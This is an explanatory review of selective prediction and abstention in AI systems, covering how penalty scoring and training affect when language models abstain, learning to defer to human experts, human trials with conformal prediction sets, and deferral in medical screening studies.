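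This seems to contradict Kalai and colleagues, who found that four larger models abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose from 0 to 0.9. The studies differed in their models, questions and wording, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Both studies included GPT-5-mini, however. On SimpleQA, it withheld 63.2% of its answers with no scoring stated and 1.5% when told that only right answers counted. Such a model may follow a plain instruction to guess but make little use of the difference between a penalty of 1 and one of 100.

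The two studies had similar results at high penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero on SimpleQA unless they used the consistency check. For now, writing a penalty into the prompt is not a reliable way to get a particular error rate.

### What abstention training adds

Developers can also put the penalty into training. TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty scoring above with t = 0.5. R-Tuning, an older method, finds training questions that the model gets wrong and teaches the model to express doubt about them.

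Such methods often beat an outside threshold on the original model, but the comparison can mislead. Training may teach a model when to abstain, or it may simply teach it to answer better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects by comparing methods at the same answer rate c. If r₀ is the original model's error rate when it always answers, then

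selective risk = r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c.

Here A is the net share of given answers that training corrected, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it answers 700 and withholds 300. The original model got 240 of those 300 wrong, so D is 240/300, or 80%. Among the 700 it still answers, training corrects 50 answers and spoils 15, a net gain of 35, so A is 35/700, or 5%. That leaves 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 mistakes, a selective risk of 125/700, or 17.9%. An outside threshold with the same D would leave 160 mistakes, or 22.9%, because it can't change any answers.

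Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with three open models and three sets of factual questions. D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL. For an outside threshold on the untrained model, D averaged 59.5% using token probability and 84.6% using semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better than a good confidence score at choosing what to withhold. Its remaining advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1%. Feng and colleagues had similarly credited SelectiveNet's results to a better classifier rather than to its learned selection.

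Another approach is to train a model only for accuracy and have it abstain when a separate confidence score falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, and they get the score from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. At matched answer rates, TAPS had a selective risk that was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The advantage over TruthRL is modest, since TAPS did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. TAPS also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't have.

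TAPS has a clearer advantage in controlling how often the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate barely changed, whereas an outside threshold can produce any answer rate without retraining. A hospital can also calibrate that threshold to certify an error rate.

These results weaken the case against accuracy-based grading in one respect. The accuracy training in TAPS gives −1 for anything but a right answer, so it rewards guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues criticise, but this does little harm when an outside threshold filters out the bad guesses. However, the training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, and Zhang and colleagues had to refit the small classifier afterwards. Most people also use chatbots without such a filter, so the criticism still applies to that use.

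In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for reducing the area under the risk-coverage curve. Their training method, RLSR, teaches the model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, but does not fix when it abstains. They report a substantially better trade-off between errors and answer rate than with several other training methods, on both familiar and new kinds of task. If this holds up, such training would complement a threshold set outside the model.

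### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A model that reasons at length can use a lot of computation before it produces a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can abstain while the model is still writing. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity after each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a fixed value r, the system stops the model and abstains. Here r is the reward for abstaining, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so it plays the same role as t.

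If the estimates are exact, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing the answer, but it can do worse than waiting to decide. Suppose r is 0.3 and the estimate has dropped to 0.28, but the next line of reasoning will settle whether the answer is right. Stopping now earns 0.3. Waiting for that line and abstaining only if it shows the answer is wrong earns an average of 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.3, or about 0.50. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as deciding at a fixed point if answers that look bad never recover before that point.

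In their tests, the rule beat the alternatives at every abstention rate. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 was right on 43% of problems when it always answered. When the system abstained on 90% of them, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Deciding from the question alone saves more computation, because the model writes nothing before abstaining. The new rule kept 63% to 86% of that saving when it abstained on 10% of problems. The value r sets how abstaining is weighed against answering but doesn't guarantee an error rate, so a user who wants a guarantee still has to calibrate it.

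### When a model abstains too often

The Qwen2.5 result also shows that heavy abstention can lose most of a model's right answers. The system gave about 9 right answers per 100 problems, although the model could have given 43. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has a much lower error rate over all questions, 0.05% against 8%, but it gives only about 5 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 72 for the second.

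Whether a model abstains too often depends on how bad a wrong answer is. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it gave 5.8 more right answers per hundred questions and 55.9 more wrong ones, or nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one. Abstaining was therefore better if a wrong answer is more than about a tenth as bad as a right answer is good.

The answers Claude Opus 4.5 withheld were more likely to be right. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to guess, so it could probably have correctly answered at least a quarter of the questions it had declined. The consistency check had a worse tradeoff still for Gemini 3 Pro, removing about one right answer for every two wrong ones.

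Penalty-based scoring counts these losses, while an error rate alone does not. With a penalty of 1, a model that withholds an answer with a 90% chance of being right gives up 0.8 points on average. But a benchmark has to apply one penalty to everyone, and wrong answers harm some users more than others. Someone solving a crossword can check a guess against the grid in seconds and loses little if it is wrong. A dog's owner who asks for a dose of prednisone may have no way to check the answer, and a guess that is right one time in four is worse for them than no answer.

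## What happens to the cases handed to people

### The error of the whole system

An error guarantee covers only the images that the classifier answers. The other patients depend on whoever reads their images next. Let c be the answer rate, r the selective risk and h the readers' error rate on the deferred images. If every deferred image gets a reading, the error rate of the whole system is

c · r + (1 − c) · h.

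Suppose the hospital's classifier answers 60% of X-rays and gets 5% of those wrong, while the radiologists would get 12% wrong if they read every X-ray. The classifier's errors then affect 3% of all X-rays (0.6 × 5%). Using the classifier leads to fewer errors than having the radiologists read everything only if errors on the deferred 40% affect less than 9% of all X-rays. The radiologists must therefore misread fewer than 22.5% of the deferred X-rays (9/40).

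Radiologists who err on 12% of all images may not manage that, because the classifier defers the images that are hard for it, and many of those will probably be hard for the radiologists too. If they err on 25% of the deferred images, the total error is 3% + 10% = 13%, and the hospital would do better without the classifier.

If radiologists read deferred images just as they would without a classifier, they make the same mistakes on those images either way, so the combination helps only if the classifier is more accurate than the radiologists on the 60% it answers. This explains the limit of 22.5%. Radiologists who err on 12% of all images and 22.5% of the deferred ones must err on 5% of the rest, which is exactly the classifier's rate. If they would err on only 3% of the images the classifier answers, a selective risk of 5% would increase the number of errors.

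Deferring to radiologists compares much more favourably with using the classifier alone. If the classifier always answered, it would be wrong on 20% of images. Images it already answers account for 3 of those 20 percentage points, and the other 17 come from the 40% it defers, so it would be wrong on 42.5% of the deferred images. Radiologists do far better, erring on 25% of them, though the hospital would have fewer errors still without the classifier.

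A stricter target for the classifier can also raise the total number of mistakes. Suppose that, for 1,000 images, a 1% target cuts the classifier's answers from 600 to 300 and its mistakes from 30 to 3. Radiologists then read an extra 300 images, on which the classifier would have made 27 mistakes. If the radiologists make 36, the total rises by nine.

### Learning to defer

Unlike a confidence score, *learning to defer* takes account of who will read the image next. In 2018, Madras and colleagues included a human expert's decision in the loss that training minimises, and *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) credits them with the first framework of this kind.

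For an image x, let p(x) be the probability that the classifier's best answer is right, and e(x) the probability that the radiologist would be right. The system makes the fewest mistakes if it defers whenever e(x) exceeds p(x). This is Chow's rule with the radiologist's chance of error, 1 − e(x), in place of the fixed cost d. If the classifier is right with probability 0.95 and the radiologist with probability 0.99, the system should defer despite the classifier's high confidence. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, it should answer.

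A human expert may have an advantage even over a perfect classifier. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that an expert probably has knowledge the classifier lacks. For example, a radiologist who has read the patient's notes may know about an operation that explains a strange shadow.

Training can't minimise the number of mistakes directly, because a small change to the network usually leaves that number the same. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag proposed one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). For the hospital, the network would have six outputs, one for each finding and one for "defer". For each training image, the loss is

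L = −log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer),

where y is the true finding, m is the radiologist's answer, and q gives the network's six probabilities. The first term rewards a high probability for the true finding. The second rewards a high probability for "defer", but only when the radiologist was right.

Suppose the most common finding among images that look alike is right 55% of the time, and the radiologist is right 70% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the six outputs are in proportion to these chances. The outputs must sum to 1, so each chance is divided by the total, 1.7. The finding gets 0.32 and "defer" gets 0.41, so the network defers, as the rule requires. A surrogate loss with this property is *consistent*, which means minimising it over all possible functions gives the best rule.

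Real networks can represent only some functions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes a 2023 result that the early surrogate losses can fail under this restriction. Minimising the loss may not find a network that makes no mistakes when paired with the expert, even if one of the chosen type exists. Researchers later designed losses to avoid this problem, including for systems that can choose among several experts.

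The classifier and the deferral rule can also be trained one after the other, which is simpler. But if the classifier is too small to learn everything, joint training lets it focus on the images that people get wrong. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analyses the gap between the two approaches with a theorem for the worst case, and its experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested a more general trend.

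Both approaches need examples of the expert's answers as well as the true labels, and such examples are scarce. The same paper proposes choosing which cases to show the expert so that fewer examples are needed. A hospital would have to collect new answers if its radiologists changed.

Learning to defer reduces the expected number of mistakes but doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. The hospital could apply the exact binomial bound to the decisions of the finished system, including the radiologists' readings. It would have to collect those readings under normal working conditions, because people may read an image differently when they know a system has passed it to them.

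### Limits on workload

A deferral rule may send people more cases than they can handle. To prevent this, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) capped the deferral rate in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They used photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, about seven in ten of which show no animal because heat or wind triggered the camera. A model scores each photograph for the presence of an animal, and the system defers to a person when the score lies between two thresholds. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the model and people together the highest accuracy within the cap.

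They chose to defer about 1% of the photographs. They estimated that people would then review about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. On a test set of about 150,000 photographs, the system deferred 1,297. The model was right on 57.7% of these and on 97.8% of the others, so the system clearly found difficult cases. But even reviewers who made no mistakes could have corrected only about 550 of the model's roughly 3,800 errors.

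When the number of deferrals is capped, the best cases to defer are those where the person improves most on the model's accuracy, which may not be those where the model is least confident. Suppose a radiologist has time for one of two images. On the first, the classifier is right with probability 0.50 and the radiologist with probability 0.55. On the second, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.95. A rule based on confidence would defer the first image and gain 0.05 correct answers on average, while deferring the second would gain 0.25.

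A cap on the average rate also doesn't limit the queue on a particular day. If the hospital takes 200 X-rays a day and defers 40% of them on average, it will have to read more than 90 on about one day in 15, even if the cases are independent.

### People who choose from prediction sets

The hospital could also give its radiologists a prediction set for each deferred image, to narrow down the possibilities. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether such sets help, in a randomised trial separate from the trials on group disparities. The main experiment had 450 paid participants from the general public, each of whom did one of three tasks:

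- name an everyday object, photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds;
- name the emotion in a Reddit comment;
- say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as a company or an athlete.

For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers matched the set coverage of the two kinds of list. Participants knew the coverage and could choose any label, including one outside the list.

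People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three labels. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels depending on the task, and their size also showed how uncertain the model was. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

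When Cresswell and colleagues kept the same model but enlarged the emotion sets from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of a given size, but fewer sets contained a single label, and people were most accurate on those.

The sets didn't consistently save time. People with conformal sets were significantly faster than both other groups on the name task, but people without help were fastest on the emotion task, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

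The model alone was more accurate than every group of people on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its most probable label was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more than people achieved with its prediction sets. The sets made people more accurate, but someone who only wanted the fewest errors on that task should have used the model alone.

### Forced or free choice

If people sometimes reject a good set, a system could require them to choose from it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a system and tested it in simulations. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested it on 2,751 people, who labelled 1,200 photographs distorted by noise, with 16 possible labels. One version allowed only labels from the set, and the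 other added an "Other" option that led to the remaining labels.

Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Forced choice gave higher accuracy than free choice across the whole range of competitive loss levels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that, although free choice lets people correct a set that omits the right label, they consistently did so less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained the right label.

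Suppose 50 of 1,000 prediction sets omit the right label. If letting people choose labels outside the set helps them get 15 of these cases right but leads them to abandon the right label in 30 others, they make 15 more mistakes overall.

The size of the sets is also critical when people must choose from them. A set that omits the right label guarantees a mistake, while a large set leaves the person many labels to choose between. The best set coverage for a particular group of people could therefore be well above or below 90%. This study's 120 calibration images allow only 120 possible thresholds, but testing each on enough people would still take many readings.

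Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduced this effort by assuming that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. They also assumed that someone who fails when the set contains the right label would have failed with any larger set. Testing the middle threshold therefore determines the result for at least half of the thresholds, and about seven tests cover all 120. This works only if the system receives the right label after each answer.

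No experiment can check the assumption directly, because nobody can see how the same person would have answered the same question with a different set. But the data are consistent with a weaker version of it. When the set contained the right label, people were more accurate on average with smaller sets, except on easy images.

The hospital should be cautious about adopting forced choice. If set coverage fell to 82% at a second hospital, the radiologists there would get at least 18% of the images wrong, however good they were. The participants in the study also had only the photograph to go on. A radiologist who knows the patient's history may have better reasons to reject a set.

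### Large sets and distorted images

Prediction sets looked less useful in an experiment with 1,000 possible labels. For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people online and asked each to label 16 ImageNet photographs. Twelve were distorted, for instance by blur or artificial snow. Participants saw no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a 95% prediction set. The top label and top ten labels came with the model's probabilities, but the prediction sets didn't. Everyone could search for other labels.

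Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The three forms of help gave similar results overall, but the results differed greatly between kinds of image.

| Kind of image | Average set size | Accuracy with top label | With top ten | With prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
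| Distorted, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On the easy distorted images, the model's top label was always right, so the extra labels could only distract people. On the hard ones, the top label was almost always wrong, while the larger sets contained the right label 90% of the time. But in the last row, people without help were right 52% of the time, so a list of 91 labels gave them no advantage. Seeing the top ten labels made people much less accurate, probably because those ten included the right label for only a fifth of those images.

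High set coverage doesn't ensure that people find the right label. When people with prediction sets mislabeled an undistorted image, the set contained the right label 60% of the time. Participants took about 20 minutes for the 16 images, and slightly longer with prediction sets or ten labels than with one label or none.

Prediction sets helped people with distorted images in an experiment where the sets for those images had high coverage. The 95% guarantee didn't apply, because distortion breaks exchangeability, and the researchers found coverage of about 80% for other selections. If a shift in the data reduced coverage further, people who trusted the sets might do worse than people without them.

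### Why the experiments differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 10 or 20 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Compared prediction sets with | no help, three labels | the same sets with free choice | no help, one label, ten labels |
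| Did the other lists show probabilities? | no | no other lists | yes |
| Result | sets improved accuracy | forced choice did better | sets helped mainly on hard images |

Set size explains much of the difference. Choosing between two labels is simple, but choosing among 91 is almost a search problem. Probabilities also matter, because a person who sees "98%" beside a label can accept it, while a person who sees only a list has to compare its members. Zhang and colleagues included probabilities in the competing displays but not with the sets, so their experiment doesn't show how well sets with probabilities would have worked.

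The first trial, in which everyone chose freely, is also consistent with the success of forced choice. On its emotion task, people chose from the set 92% of the time, and the sets contained the right answer 92% of the time. These rates would match whether people rejected exactly the sets that lacked the right answer or rejected 8% of sets at random. If they rejected sets at random, they gained almost nothing from being free to do so.

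*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor could calculate the expected loss of each decision. But a set of two diagnoses doesn't show which is more probable, and its 90% coverage may not hold for a particular patient. Given the same set, one doctor might reasonably treat the more dangerous disease, while another orders a test.

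All three groups of researchers recruited ordinary internet users for tasks that needed no professional training. Their results are good evidence that long lists are hard to use, but weaker evidence about how a radiologist would treat a set of two diagnoses.

### Telling people that the system abstained

Simulations of deferral usually combine a model's answers with readings that people made earlier, without any AI. This assumes that people read a deferred case as they would read any other. Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption on 198 people recruited online. Each person viewed 80 photographs that the system had deferred and judged whether an animal was present in each. The message beside each photograph gave the model's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, both or neither.

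People were right 61.9% of the time when they knew only that the model had deferred, and 58.4% of the time when they knew nothing about its output. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but this is a guess, since they didn't measure concentration or time.

Showing people only the model's prediction reduced their accuracy overall. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. Even without seeing the prediction, people tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so a correct prediction could help them less.

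The researchers chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Given the two effects above, showing the prediction should help if the model is right on more than 63% of the deferred images. The model was right on 57.7% of all the images the system deferred in the test set, so the expected loss from showing the prediction would be about 0.7 points instead of the 1.8 implied by the balanced selection. Hiding predictions is therefore sensible for this system, but not necessarily for others.

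A later experiment with clinicians found a more worrying effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of whom practised hospital medicine. In an online survey, the clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions.

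These are the results for the conditions on which the system would abstain.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the increase in unnecessary treatments but not in missed ones. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

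When the model abstained on a disease, some clinicians may have concluded that the patient didn't have it. To continue the survey, they had to confirm that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but that doesn't show how they reasoned about each case. Another possible reason is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the others. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also had more physicians and older clinicians.

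The experiment isolated the effect of withholding predictions because it chose at random who saw them. The comparison with no AI is weaker because clinicians always saw those cases first, and their attention may have changed during the survey. The system chose what to withhold by checking the true diagnoses, rather than by using a confidence score or a formal error guarantee. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. In the hospital example above, more than half of the classifier's withheld answers would be right, so abstaining would deprive people of useful advice more often.

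The two studies are compatible. Bondi and colleagues asked a single yes-or-no question and compared the same people's answers with and without a message about deferral. In the other study, clinicians saw predictions for some diseases and none for others, and their work was compared with work done without AI. A message that makes someone look harder at one photograph may still make a doctor overlook one disease among three.

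Such changes can cancel the benefit of deferral. Suppose the classifier answers 60% of images and defers the rest, and the radiologists working alone would err on 8% of the first group and 18% of the second, or 12% overall. If the classifier errs on 5% of the images it answers, the total error rate falls to 10.2%. But if the message about deferral raises the radiologists' error rate on the deferred images from 18% to 23%, the total is 12.2%, slightly worse than without the classifier.

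### Robots that ask for help

Some deferred cases are easy for the person who receives them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. The language model generates several possible next steps, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. The robot carries out the step if only one is left and asks a person if there are several. A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave", for example, may need to ask which bowl.

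The aim is for the robot to complete tasks with at least a user-chosen probability, 1 − ε, while asking for as little help as possible. With ε at 10%, the prediction sets must include the right step at least 90% of the time. If the person always picks the right step when the set contains it, the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time on one-step tasks. The steps it takes alone can have an error rate above 10%, for the same reason that single-finding sets can.

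Errors also build up over a long task. If each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole task would succeed 59% of the time. One remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. Each calibration task gets the score of its worst-fitting correct step, so a threshold that includes this step also includes the task's other correct steps.

Someone who gave an ambiguous order knows which bowl they meant, so they should make almost no errors on the deferred cases. A radiologist lacks this advantage, because a blurred X-ray may be ambiguous to everyone. Deferral therefore works better when the person has the missing information than when the case is hard because nobody has it.

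Even easy questions become a burden if the robot asks too many. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as a basic baseline and tries to improve on it by considering whether an action is feasible. If the robot can rule out an impossible step, it has one less option to ask about.

### Deferral in medical screening

In medicine, researchers have often tested deferral on old records. In 2022, Leibig and colleagues simulated it for breast cancer screening in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their AI system used two thresholds to sort mammograms into confidently normal, confidently suspicious and uncertain. It handled the confidently normal ones itself and referred the rest to a radiologist without revealing its classification. Another version added a warning, called a *safety net*, for confidently suspicious mammograms.

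The simulation compared this arrangement with the AI system alone and with a single radiologist without AI support. Radiologists had read all the referred mammograms during the original screening, before any such system existed, so the simulation couldn't detect changes in behaviour like those that Jabbour and colleagues found.

The study also didn't isolate abstention, because the radiologist received both the uncertain and the suspicious mammograms. The two thresholds determined which mammograms were referred, but a threshold alone provides no formal guarantee about future errors. The analysis included only cancers found at screening and women whose normal result was confirmed by follow-up, so it couldn't show whether the safety net would have caught cancers that screening missed.

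CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues presented in 2023, is closer to learning to defer. It uses past cases to learn when to rely on an AI system's opinion and when to rely on the clinicians'. Deferral can help only if the two make different mistakes. Past cases can show that they do, but not how clinicians would read a case if they knew why it had been handed to them.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to prostate pathology in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. The conformal guarantee covers the model's prediction sets but not the readings of a pathologist who examines the uncertain samples. A low error rate among the confident predictions therefore can't by itself show that deferral made the whole diagnosis more accurate.

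The largest body of evidence from practice comes from PRAIM, a study within the German breast cancer screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the study, which included more than 460,000 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites. The AI system marked mammograms that it classified as normal with high confidence and used a safety net for those it classified as suspicious with high confidence. It showed no prediction for the rest.

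The review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease* describes a study in which 260,739 of 463,094 women had their mammograms read with AI support between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, 17.6% more than in the control group, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. They also recalled a smaller share of women for further tests.

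These results are encouraging because they come from ordinary screening, with radiologists who knew about the AI system and could react to it. But they don't show that abstention caused the gain. PRAIM was an implementation study, not a randomised trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the AI group, the system withheld predictions on uncertain cases, but it also provided normal labels and safety-net warnings, and the warnings alone might explain the extra cancers detected. Separating these effects would take a trial with another group of radiologists who also saw the uncertain predictions.

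Two radiologists read each uncertain mammogram, as was usual in the programme. Few hospitals could have two doctors read every deferred X-ray, so the result may not carry over to places where one doctor reads them all. The study relied on training for the radiologists and live monitoring by the vendor rather than on a formal error guarantee. It also allowed updates to the AI algorithm during the study, and a guarantee calibrated on one version would not have covered the next.
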